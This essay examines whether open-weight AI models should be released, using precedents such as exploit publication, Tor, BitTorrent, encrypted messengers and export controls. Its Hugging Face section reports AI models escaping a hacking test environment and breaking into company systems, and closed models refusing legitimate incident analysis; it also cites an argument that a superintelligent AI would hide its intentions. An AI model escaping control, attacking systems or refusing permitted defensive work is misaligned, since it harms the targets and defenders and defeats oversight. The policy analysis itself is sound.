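Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 1* examined 94,597 flaws. Exploit code existed for 23 percent, but researchers had observed attacks on only 2 percent. Attacks were seven times as likely on flaws with exploit code. The same result could appear even if publishing the code had no effect, so it is not strong evidence against publication.

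Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 flaws are easy to exploit and the rest are hard. Attackers exploit 10 percent of the easy flaws and 1 percent of the hard ones, whether or not anyone publishes exploit code. Researchers also prefer the easy flaws, and publish exploit code for 180 of them and 20 of the hard ones.

| Flaws | Easy | Hard | Expected number exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
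| With published code | 180 | 20 | 18.2 | 9.1% |
| Without published code | 20 | 780 | 9.8 | 1.2% |

Flaws with published code are about seven times as likely to be attacked here, even though the code doesn't affect whether they are attacked. Researchers can adjust for how easy a flaw seems to exploit, but their ratings may not capture what attracts attackers to it.

Publication can also make existing attacks visible. Security companies use exploit code to program their products to detect attacks, so recorded attacks may rise even if the real number does not. Sometimes a researcher publishes code after hearing that criminals are already exploiting the flaw, so attacks that seem to follow publication actually began before it.

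Even a perfect comparison of individual flaws would miss some effects of publication. Attackers have limited time, so a new exploit may draw them away from other targets without increasing the total number of attacks. Publication may also make developers more careful with all their software, including products with no published flaws.

The effect of a single release such as Mirai is even harder to assess, because we can't observe what would have happened without it. Many of those who used Mirai might otherwise have turned to BASHLITE, earlier malware that infected similar devices and whose source code had leaked in 2015. But BASHLITE was slower at finding new devices to infect, so Mirai's release probably still made a difference.

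### Whether anyone could fix the targets

The harm from these releases depended on what attackers could already do, and even more on whether anyone was able and willing to fix the targeted systems.

| Release | What needed fixing | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| SATAN | Known flaws and unsafe settings | Administrators, who could run SATAN themselves |
| Metasploit | Flaws in particular products | Developers first, then their customers |
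| Mirai | Factory passwords and a flaw in some routers | Mainly manufacturers and internet providers |
| Hidden Tear and Babuk | No single flaw | Every organisation or person who might become a victim |

SATAN gave repair instructions to administrators who could fix the problems without waiting for anyone else, though Farmer's survey showed that many did not fix them. Metasploit also helps administrators defend their systems, since they can use the same exploit as an attacker to check whether a patch works.

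The owner of a camera infected by Mirai usually did not know it, because the camera still worked and the victim of the attack was someone else. Owners therefore had little reason to act, and manufacturers often could not update devices they had already sold. Infections fell where a large company could act for its customers. Deutsche Telekom patched its routers automatically soon after the November attack. On Telefónica Colombia's network, the number of infected devices fell by 98.5 percent between September and February, which Antonakakis and colleagues take as a sign that the company intervened.

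No patch could remove the weakness that ransomware exploits, because any program that can change files can also encrypt them. Potential victims had to keep separate backups, restrict access and fix any flaws that could let an intruder in. Sometimes the ransomware itself was the easiest thing to attack, as with Hidden Tear. Publishing Hidden Tear and Babuk therefore put little useful pressure on developers to make repairs, so one of the main arguments for publishing attack tools does not apply to them.

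By this standard, releasing a model that is good at finding software flaws is easier to justify than releasing one that helps with attacks that have no easy fix. Even for software flaws, the Cyentia results suggest giving defenders access first. Because users can use a model on new targets, its developer cannot arrange every fix in advance.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an open-weight model helped defenders in a way supporters of release had predicted. AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems and took several passwords and other credentials. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reports more than 17,000 recorded events, which staff wanted to analyse with AI's help. They first tried leading closed models, but the work required submitting real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked. Fortune (2026) identifies these models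 as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

The staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They ran it on their own machines, so none of the stolen credentials or attack data had to leave the company. Together with other automated analysis, the model helped them reconstruct the attack in hours rather than days.

The attack itself came from closed models. OpenAI had been testing how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, could hack with some of their safeguards reduced. The models escaped the test environment and reached the internet. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that the defenders therefore had less capable tools than the attacker, and that safeguards on commercial models mainly restrict people who follow the rules.

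Hugging Face says that GLM analysed the attack, which other AI systems had already helped detect. This is a narrower role than RedMonk suggests when it writes that Hugging Face had to turn to GLM to defend itself. Hugging Face also says that the episode is no argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advises companies to have a suitable model ready to run before an emergency. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but the refusals and the need to protect stolen data were real problems.

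Closed developers could solve part of this problem by giving verified defenders access to models with fewer restrictions, an approach Mishcon de Reya favours. Such tiered access would not help a company that could not get approval in time or could not send its data to an outside provider. The breach is therefore good evidence that some defenders need a capable model they can run themselves. It is much weaker evidence that releasing stronger models would help defenders more than attackers, because this attacker did not need open weights and one incident cannot show how often other attackers would use them.

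## Tor, BitTorrent and encrypted messengers

Tor, BitTorrent and encrypted messengers have both lawful and harmful uses. Criminals rely on all three, but so do millions of other people, and most democracies have never banned them. If societies can live with these tools, they might also be able to live with open-weight models that some people misuse.

### Tor and its hidden services

Tor is a free network for using the internet anonymously. It wraps each request in layers of encryption and sends it through three volunteer-run relays, so that no single relay has both the user's address and the destination. Tor also supports hidden services, which are websites that people can reach only through the network and whose location stays secret.

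Eric Jardine, Andrew Lindner and Gareth Owenson estimated how many people visit these sites in *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network* (2020). They ran about 1 percent of Tor's entry relays, the first of the three, from the end of 2018 to August 2019. The operator of an entry relay can see a user's internet address, which indicates their country, but not which site they are visiting. But connections to hidden services have a distinctive pattern, so the researchers could count them without knowing which service each user visited.

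On an average day in an average country, about 6.7 percent of Tor users connected to hidden services. The share was 7.8 percent in countries that the American organisation Freedom House rates as free, 6.7 percent in partly free countries and 4.8 percent in countries that are not free. Earlier research had found that much of the traffic to hidden services went to drug markets and child abuse sites. Jardine, Lindner and Owenson concluded that Tor's harms fall disproportionately on free countries and that people under repressive governments get more of the benefit.

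The Tor Project, which maintains the network, objected that the study treated all hidden services as harmful and all other sites as harmless. Facebook, the BBC and The New York Times run hidden services so that people can reach them despite censorship. In *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?*, Lindner accepts that some hidden services are harmless but thinks it would be naive to doubt that most of the traffic is bad for society.

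The averages also give Liechtenstein as much weight as the United States, and some small, free countries have few Tor users but an unusually high share visiting hidden services. This probably doesn't fully explain the higher average for free countries, because Lindner found somewhat higher shares in large free countries too. Even if every visit to a hidden service were criminal, more than nine in ten Tor users on a typical day would not have taken part.

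An earlier claim that 80 percent of visits to hidden services went to child abuse sites had a different weakness, because the study behind it counted requests for the services' addresses. A Tor developer quoted in SC Media's *Tor creators debate research* pointed out that someone who spends hours on one site makes about one request, while someone who looks at 100 sites for a second each makes about 100.

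Police have closed many hidden markets without breaking Tor's encryption. In October 2013 FBI agents arrested Ross Ulbricht, who ran the drug market Silk Road, in a San Francisco library while he was logged in as its administrator. In June 2017 Dutch police secretly took over another market, Hansa, and ran it for about a month. During that time American authorities shut down AlphaBay, a larger rival, and many of its customers moved to Hansa, where the police recorded their orders and delivery addresses.

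The online drug trade survived these operations. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?*, found that sales recovered within a few months of a wave of closures in November 2014. Police can catch particular sellers and make buyers nervous, but new markets open as long as there is demand.

### BitTorrent and the Grokster ruling

BitTorrent, which the programmer Bram Cohen released in 2001, is a method of distributing large files. It divides a file into pieces, which downloaders also send to one another, so nobody has to pay for a powerful server. Linux developers use it to distribute their software, and many other people use it to copy films without permission.

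The leading American case on file sharing concerned two other programs, Grokster and StreamCast's Morpheus. Film studios, record companies and music publishers sued both companies over their users' copying. A study for the studios found that nearly 90 percent of the files on Grokster's network were copyrighted works, although the companies disputed its method. Copyright owners had won nearly all the earlier cases against file-sharing companies, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the lower courts ruled for Grokster and StreamCast. They relied on a 1984 decision about Sony's video recorders, under which the seller of a product with substantial lawful uses is not responsible for copyright infringement merely because some customers misuse it.

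In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), whose text WIPO publishes, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. It left the Sony rule in place but held that anyone who distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement. The Court relied on three kinds of evidence:

- Both companies pursued former users of Napster, an earlier music-sharing service that courts had found liable. One proposed StreamCast advertisement asked where those users had gone when "the lights went off".
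- Neither company tried to filter out copyrighted files, and StreamCast blocked the internet addresses of organisations that it thought were monitoring its network.
- Both earned money from advertising, so more copying meant more revenue.

Neither the lack of filters nor the advertising would have been enough on its own. The Court also left open how much lawful use protects a seller who does not promote infringement. Three justices thought Grokster had shown too little lawful use, and three thought it had shown enough. Justice Breyer, one of the latter three, noted that only about 9 percent of recordings on Sony's machines had been of programmes whose owners clearly had no objection.

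Grokster closed later that year, but Cohen had not promoted BitTorrent for infringement, and his program remained legal. Copyright owners instead pursued index sites, which help people find files to download. In 2013 a federal appeals court applied the Grokster rule to the index site isoHunt, which then closed. Swedish police seized the servers of another index site, The Pirate Bay, in 2006, but it was back within days. In 2009 a court convicted four men of helping its users infringe copyright, but the site outlasted their sentences.

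Evidence from Britain suggests that pressure on index sites works better when it covers many of them at once. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, compared heavy users of blocked sites with people who had used them less. When internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users mostly went to other sites or found ways around the block. When providers blocked 53 sites in November 2014, affected users increased their use of legal subscription services by 7 to 12 percent.

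Cheap streaming probably did more than lawsuits to reduce unauthorized music copying. American record companies sued or threatened about 35,000 people between 2003 and 2008, but file sharing remained common. The research firm Ipsos estimated from a survey that people in Norway copied 1.2 billion songs without permission in 2008 but only 210 million in 2012, as Spotify and similar services spread. Because the survey covered only one country, its results cannot be used to separate the effect of streaming from other causes.

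Lawful services have to stay attractive to keep people from turning to piracy. The tracking company MUSO counted 130 billion visits to piracy sites in 2020 and 229 billion in 2023. Film studios were moving their work to separate subscription services during those years, though pirated comics accounted for part of the growth.

### EncroChat and ordinary messengers

Messengers such as WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption. The sender's phone encrypts each message and only the recipient's phone can decrypt it, so the company that carries the message cannot read it. These apps gave billions of people the kind of protection that PGP had offered a much smaller group.

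EncroChat sold encrypted phones for about €1,000 each, plus €1,500 for a six-month subscription with round-the-clock support. Users could erase a phone with a special code, for instance during an arrest, and a reseller could erase it remotely. French police began investigating the company in 2017 because they kept finding its phones in operations against organised crime. They discovered that the company used servers in France and eventually installed a device that gave them access to users' messages, according to Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023). Eurojust and Europol (2020) reported that police read many of the messages in real time.

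Investigators collected more than 115 million conversations from an estimated 60,000 users. By June 2023, this had led to 6,558 arrests, and authorities had seized or frozen nearly €900 million. These figures come from the agencies that ran the operation, which reported arrests rather than convictions. Still, the operation shows that police can achieve a lot against an encrypted service without weakening encryption for everyone else.

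Police could justify searching EncroChat's whole network because they believed criminals used it widely. The same operation against WhatsApp would expose the conversations of billions of people who are not suspects. Governments have therefore looked for ways to make ordinary messaging companies search for or hand over particular content, and these efforts are still disputed.

The main dispute in the European Union is over Chat Control, opponents' name for a law against child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's 2022 proposal included scanning encrypted messages. In July 2026 the EU adopted temporary rules that let companies scan messages voluntarily until 2028 but exempt end-to-end encrypted apps, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

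By late November, negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages from the permanent law too, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They still disagreed about other messages. At least nine governments wanted to let companies search for new images and signs of grooming as well as known images. The European Parliament wanted to limit searches to particular users and require a judge's permission (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*).

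A document leaked on December 1 then showed that Ireland, which was chairing the talks for the member states, had proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the German Bar Association warned this could permit client-side scanning, in which software checks a message on the phone before encrypting it. Nearly 600 scientists signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). The negotiators planned to finish on December 8.

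The British dispute is about stored data, which can include message backups. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to an iCloud account on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read the contents. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British government secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to read the contents, and that Apple withdrew the feature in Britain in February 2025.

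The UK government refused for almost two years to confirm that the order to Apple existed. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed it on November 19, 2026, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), but has not yet considered whether the order was lawful. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that the parties are aiming for a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027.

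### Child abuse material

Child sexual abuse material is the clearest example of a harm that societies have neither stopped nor accepted. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* finds that it is widely available through Tor and that people search for it there. The study cites a 2013 survey that found it on 206 of 1,171 hidden services, or 17.6 percent. The researchers who conducted the survey wanted support for further development of hidden services to stop. A later study found such material on 12 percent of the sites it examined on Freenet, another anonymity network.

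Police do infiltrate these groups. *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation* describes how Brazilian federal police monitored a forum on Tor from 2014 to 2016. But such work is slow, and each image harms the child it shows for as long as it circulates. Spotify gave people who wanted music a lawful alternative, but there can be no lawful substitute for this material.

Image models that people run themselves have already added to the problem of child sexual abuse material. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove this material, reported that offenders were using openly available models to make it offline, where nobody could detect them.

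### Which responses work for a privately run model

People dealt with misuse of these tools by holding its promoters liable, pressing intermediaries to act, investigating individual users and offering lawful alternatives. They also tolerated some of the remaining harm. Most of these responses are harder when a model runs on someone's own computer.

**Liability.** The Grokster rule covers copyright, but legislators could write a similar rule for other harms. It would apply to someone who offers a model for fraud or advertises that it will help with attacks. It would rarely apply to the developer of a general-purpose model, which has far more lawful uses than Grokster had. A developer that trains its model to refuse harmful requests can also show that it tried to prevent misuse. People who remove those safeguards and advertise the result would be easier to hold liable, if they can be identified.

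Hugging Face and other hosting sites can remove a model, much as internet providers can block an index site. Payment companies can also press sites to tighten their rules, as they did in 2025 with Civitai, a site for sharing image models, which then banned models made to imitate real people. Measures like these reduce casual misuse, just as blocking 53 piracy sites changed what many people did. But they cannot recall copies, and a determined attacker needs only one that works. In March 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model through BitTorrent, and the French company Mistral has since used BitTorrent for official releases.

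Most people would have to rent servers to run the largest open models. A cloud company knows who pays the bill and can close an account or answer a court order. But it normally does not see what a customer's model writes, and the customer may choose a company in a country with looser oversight. Cloud companies' control also weakens with time, since Epoch AI's estimate implies that a capability that requires a rented server today may be available on a home computer within a year.

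**Police work.** EncroChat's users had to communicate, and that gave police a way in through the company's servers. Someone who questions a model on their own computer communicates with nobody, so police can seldom intervene at that stage. They have to rely on traces that the crime itself leaves:

- A fraudster has to contact victims and receive money.
- A hacker leaves records on the victim's network.
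- Someone who makes abuse images may leave no trace outside their own computer until they share them.
- Someone preparing a biological attack has to obtain materials and equipment, but police may not notice until people fall ill.

A seized computer may contain the user's prompts, but that mostly helps police to prove a crime they already know about.

**Lawful alternatives.** Most people who copied music wanted something a company could sell them, and the same is true of most AI users. Hosted models with good safeguards can satisfy them, though not people who want exactly what the safeguards prevent. A better hosted service could still reduce demand for unrestricted models among legitimate users, such as the security staff at Hugging Face whose requests closed models refused.

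The long record of tolerating Tor and BitTorrent would be little reassurance if one person could use an AI model to start an epidemic, because a single user of those tools can do only limited harm. An unauthorised copy of a song cost its owner at most one sale. Record companies lost a great deal in total, but courts and streaming services had time to respond. The case of child abuse material shows that democracies may keep a tool legal even when some of its users do terrible harm to victims, but each offender still harms a limited number of people.

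### Waiting for the first serious harm

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks governments will respond to open-weight models before the damage becomes intolerable. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he wrote that he was neutral about such models but doubted that releasing them would remain sustainable. He valued them because they let people own their AI instead of using it on a company's terms.

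Alexander argues that people resist even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster but react strongly once one has begun, so campaigners should demand early action only when waiting for the first warning would be too late. He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI is such a case because the system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He doesn't include crime with open models, because if hackers used them to do billions of dollars' worth of damage, governments would ban the models long before the internet collapsed.

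Alexander applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. Most attackers have been incompetent, and the median death toll of the attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list is zero. AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so he expects a small attack to come first, perhaps anthrax letters that kill two people instead of one, and he expects governments to respond with a ban.

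His own strongest counterargument is that bioterrorism is very rare and AI is improving quickly, so there may be no attack during the period when attacks are still small. A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose attacks happen independently at an average rate of r a year, and AI takes T years to go from doubling their effect to multiplying it by a thousand. Then:

chance of no warning attack = e^(−rT)

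If T is one year and attacks happen once every two years on average, the chance of no warning is 61 percent. With two attacks a year, it falls to 14 percent. Alexander essentially answers that AI will raise the attack rate, r, by making attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. He also thinks hacking alone will be enough to alarm governments.

The argument also requires investigators to realise that AI had helped with the first attack, and a privately run model leaves no record with any company. A ban would also come too late for weights already in circulation. When Napster was in legal trouble, StreamCast prepared to attract Napster's 32 million users, and the programs that followed had no central server for a court to shut down. The model used in the first attack would likewise remain available, as would any stronger models released before the ban. Alexander's approach is safe only if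 people can tolerate the models already public by then.

He also estimates that open models are about six months behind the best closed ones, and counts this delay as time to prepare for dangerous AI. Governments could also use it to prepare for misuse. If tests showed that a closed model could help someone make a biological weapon, governments would have a warning about future open models before anyone had died.

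## Open source under sanctions and great-power rivalry

A ban on open-weight models would come too late for copies already in circulation. Governments faced a similar problem when they tried to keep open-source software from rival countries. They could not take back public code, but they could cut people off from the services, companies and projects around it.

### What American export rules leave out

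The Export Administration Regulations control American exports of software, goods and technical knowledge, especially those with both civilian and military uses, but mostly exclude software that is already public. *§ 734.7 Published*, a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, excludes unclassified software that anyone can get "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting the software on a public website is enough. According to the Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software*, the exclusion also covers compiled programs and open hardware designs, and the European Union has a similar one.

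The Entity List names foreign organisations that Americans may not freely supply. An American programmer may need a licence to e-mail an unpublished program to a Chinese company on that list, but can post the same program on a public website, where the company can download it.

There are exceptions for encryption and guns. Someone who publishes an unusual encryption method may have to e-mail the code's web address to the bureau and the National Security Agency, as the Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* explains. The controls also apply to files posted on the internet if a 3D printer or machine tool can use them directly to make a gun. The gun rule is probably the closest precedent for controlling dangerous weights because it depends on what people can do with a file, but it does nothing about copies that people already have.

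Sanctions are a separate system, run by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), and they restrict dealings with particular people, companies and places. The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025) warns that many of them apply whether or not the software is public, and that people can break them without knowing. Most sanctions exempt "informational materials", which seem to include source code. If a programmer at a sanctioned company sends an unrequested bug fix, the maintainer can review, change and use it. But discussing improvements with the programmer could count as providing a service. A driver that makes the company's own processor work with Linux would probably be a problem even if nobody had asked for it.

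These examples are the foundation's interpretation, because OFAC had not issued clear guidance on open source. They also apply only to OFAC's targets. Huawei is on the Entity List but not on OFAC's main sanctions list, so its engineers could keep contributing to Linux.

### How five restrictions worked

| Case | What people lost or risked losing | What stayed available | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
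| GitHub users in sanctioned places, 2019 | Private and paid services | Most public projects | Russia is planning a state-run site |
| Huawei, 2019 | Google's apps, services and technical support | Android's open code | HarmonyOS |
| RISC-V, an open chip standard, 2019–2020 | Nothing yet, but members feared restrictions | The published standard | A Swiss association replaced the American foundation |
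| Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service, 2022 | Its website, its GitHub accounts and its lawful American users | The running program and copies of its code | Other people reposted the code |
| Russian Linux maintainers, 2024 | Their official roles | The kernel and its updates | A Russian version that depends on the original |

**GitHub.** When GitHub restricted users to comply with American sanctions, developers who had kept their code private lost more than those who had published it. In July 2019 it confirmed restrictions on users in Iran, Syria, Crimea and other sanctioned places, according to Silicon Republic's *GitHub has blocked developers from Iran, Syria and Crimea* (2019). GitHub's *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019) explains that these users lost access to their private repositories, which only invited people can see, but could still use and contribute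 to public ones. They could regain access to a private project by making it public. Under GitHub's current policy, this cannot be undone, and restricted users are not allowed to download their private work.

GitHub later obtained an OFAC licence to restore full service in Iran, and lifted its restrictions in Syria after the United States eased sanctions there. It still offers only limited services in Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk, and none in North Korea.

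Russia's digital ministry wants a domestic replacement for GitHub. CNews' *В России создадут суверенный GitHub для доверенного ПО* (2026) describes the plan as at least the third attempt at a state repository, although Russia has many private repositories. Businesses would have to use the state repository and pay for it. Anyone can install Git for free, so the hard part of replacing GitHub is probably attracting the developers who already collaborate there.

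The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. Google then stopped supplying its closed apps and technical support for new Huawei phones, according to ABS-CBN's *Google suspends some business with Huawei after Trump blacklist*. Existing phones kept the Play Store. Huawei could still use Android's open code, though Fortune (2019) expected security updates to reach it more slowly. According to Firstpost, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, told Reuters that nobody had the legal right to deny a company Android's open-source licence.

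Huawei announced its own operating system, HarmonyOS, that August. The first versions for phones, in 2021, used much of Android's open code and could run Android apps. Huawei did not launch a version without Android's code or support for its apps until 2024. Because Android's code was public, Huawei could keep selling phones during the roughly five years it took to write a replacement.

HarmonyOS succeeded mainly in China, where Google's services were already unavailable, so buyers lost little. Huawei's phone sales abroad fell steeply, partly because the United States also cut off its supply of advanced chips in 2020. Huawei said it had spent years preparing for a loss of Android, so US restrictions probably sped up HarmonyOS rather than causing it.

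**RISC-V.** A processor can carry out only a fixed set of elementary instructions. RISC-V is an open set of such instructions, developed at Berkeley, that any company may use in its chips for free. In November 2019 its foundation, then registered in Delaware, announced that it would move to Switzerland because members were worried about future political disruption. No government had restricted RISC-V at the time. The new Swiss association opened in March 2020.

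Moving the RISC-V association abroad made its membership, meetings and trademark harder for the US government to reach, but did not change anyone's access to the published standard. American companies and citizens still had to obey American law, and in 2023 some members of Congress proposed requiring them to get a licence to work on RISC-V with Chinese companies. The Commerce Department has been more lenient towards standards in general. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"* describes a July 2024 rule that, under certain conditions, lets people share unpublished technical information while developing a standard. Participants had been unsure whether they could do so when companies on the Entity List were present.

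Tornado Cash pools people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily match a withdrawal to a deposit. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned it in August 2022, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder more than $455 million. GitHub removed the code and suspended the accounts of Tornado Cash's developers, and the main website went offline. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, then reposted the code for teaching. In September, OFAC said that Americans could copy, publish and discuss the code, and GitHub restored it.

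Tornado Cash itself never stopped, because it runs on a blockchain, a record that thousands of computers maintain together. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the power to change its central programs. For that reason, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit overturned the sanctions on those programs in November 2024. The law let the Treasury block foreigners' property, and the court held that a program nobody can control or keep others from using is not property. The Treasury lifted the remaining sanctions in March 2025.

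The ruling is a limited precedent for open weights. A developer who releases a model also loses control of it, but may still claim rights in it and sell licences, which nobody could do with the Tornado Cash programs. The ruling did not protect the developers from prosecution. In August 2025 a jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

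On October 18, 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, removed 11 Russians from the kernel's list of maintainers, according to CyberInsider. His only explanation was "various compliance requirements". Six days later another maintainer, James Bottomley (2024), apologised for how the project had handled the removals and summarised the legal advice it had received, which was that nobody could stay on the list if their employer was under OFAC sanctions or owned by a company that was. He hoped the project would not also have to remove the Russians' existing patches. In a later message he said that he had no official capacity. heise online's *Dismissed Linux maintainers* reports that those affected could return if they proved that their employer was not on the sanctions list.

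The Record's *Russia says it might build its own Linux community* quotes the digital ministry's promise of an "alternative structure". Russia already had a centre for kernel security, with a project page from February 2022, but the centre's work shows that the country is still far from independent. According to the release notes in linuxtesting.ru's *Новости центра* (2026), the centre's May 31 version started from the latest upstream update, which fixed more than 50 faults. The centre added one patch, which a Russian developer had adapted from someone else's work. Russia can probably maintain a separate kernel for a while, but so far copying the original has taken much less work.

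### What can still be withdrawn

Public code remained available despite all of these restrictions. The restrictions worked on things that required someone's continued cooperation, such as an account, technical support, a trademark or a place in the project. Manufacturers can copy Android, for instance, but need Google's permission to use the Android name.

A restriction hurt more when more of a product's value lay in those things. Huawei's customers in China had never relied on Google's services, while many customers elsewhere would not buy a phone without them. The cases also only partly support the claim that restrictions create foreign competitors. Huawei did build a competitor, but it had a large company's budget and a huge home market. The Russian centre still takes most of its fixes from the original kernel.

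### The American exemption for open weights

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the first American export control on model weights. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and companies would have needed a licence to send their weights to many countries. The rule exempted published weights because the Commerce Department judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks at the time. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, so it would not have restricted capabilities that people could already download.

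The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to start complying, so the rule was never tested. The administration objected to the burden on business and to the rule's treatment of friendly countries, most of which faced limits on American chips. The rule's threshold might not have stayed useful for long. Jared Kaplan says most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

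### Kimi K3 and the debate about a ban

With Chinese models, US officials worried instead about what Americans might download. In 2025 they considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, publishing a security warning, and making American hosts liable for breaches involving Chinese models. Colleagues who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all these plans, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. In June 2026 a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

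Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on July 17 and promised to release its weights within ten days. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that the administration supported open weights and ordinary distillation but treated large-scale, covert distillation of American models as theft. Meanwhile, the British and American government testing institutes found K3 much worse at hacking than other leading models, which weakened the case for treating it as an emergency.

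An Entity List designation would probably not have cut off American access to the weights themselves, although Axios writes that it would effectively do so without a licence. The list restricts what Americans supply to a company, and published software is largely outside the export rules. A designation could still have frightened American businesses away.

Treasury sanctions on Moonshot could have gone further. K3's licence requires larger companies that sell access to models to make an agreement with Moonshot, and Americans generally may not make agreements with a sanctioned company. Someone who had already downloaded K3 could probably have kept using it, but the largest American hosts could no longer have lawfully sold access to it.

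The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises the New York Times' account of what followed. OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on Chinese competitors, citing national security. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against the restrictions, partly through the industry letter of July 24, because they feared such limits would secure the two companies' hold on the market. OpenAI told the newspaper that both open and closed models had a role. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

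By late August the administration had dropped the bans for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. Diplomacy may have been a reason alongside industry pressure, since President Xi Jinping was due to visit in September and officials had already spared DeepSeek for diplomatic reasons. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models after release and leaves the question of Chinese models unresolved.

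Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the United States had not added any Chinese developer to the Entity List for distillation by mid-October. Zhou describes a narrower response that includes limits on government purchases, support for American open models, and technical defences such as Anthropic's measures against distillation.

According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the Commerce Department issued a rule on November 16 to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. That approach fits the history of software better than a ban on downloads would, because a company that rents out chips can end a customer's access, but nobody can revoke access to a file of weights once it has been downloaded.

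### China's draft controls

China has begun to worry about losing technology too, and on October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Other technologies would need a licence. The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it did not target any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

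AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft AI export rules cover running restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps and APIs. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and offers a simpler licensing process for open-source exports.

The exemption protects models such as K3 that people have already downloaded, but it does not guarantee that the next one will be released. If a new model contained restricted technology, its developer would apparently need permission before publishing the weights, and officials could refuse. Beijing's lenient treatment of online access makes sense because a Chinese company can cut off a foreign customer later but cannot take back weights it has published.

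### Influence abroad and help to rivals

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that people will adopt the best models they can get, so the United States should compete with better open models instead of banning Chinese ones. It compares a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, and blames those tariffs for higher prices at home and China's growing dominance elsewhere. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Chinese carmakers had low costs and would probably have expanded abroad anyway. The point about adoption is stronger. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing its K3 model let Moonshot reach customers through other companies' chips when it had too few of its own.

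The opposing view is that a country that publishes its best models also gives them to its rivals. This has already happened in both directions. The Chinese military has allegedly used Meta's models, and the American companies Perplexity and Prime Intellect built on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

The history of Android suggests that adoption gives a country less power than supporters of open models sometimes imply. Google could put pressure on Huawei through the closed services it controlled, but not through Android's open code. A country whose companies publish weights gains users but cannot threaten to cut them off. It can still shape what those users see, as the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 showed. Its companies may also win customers for later models and paid services.

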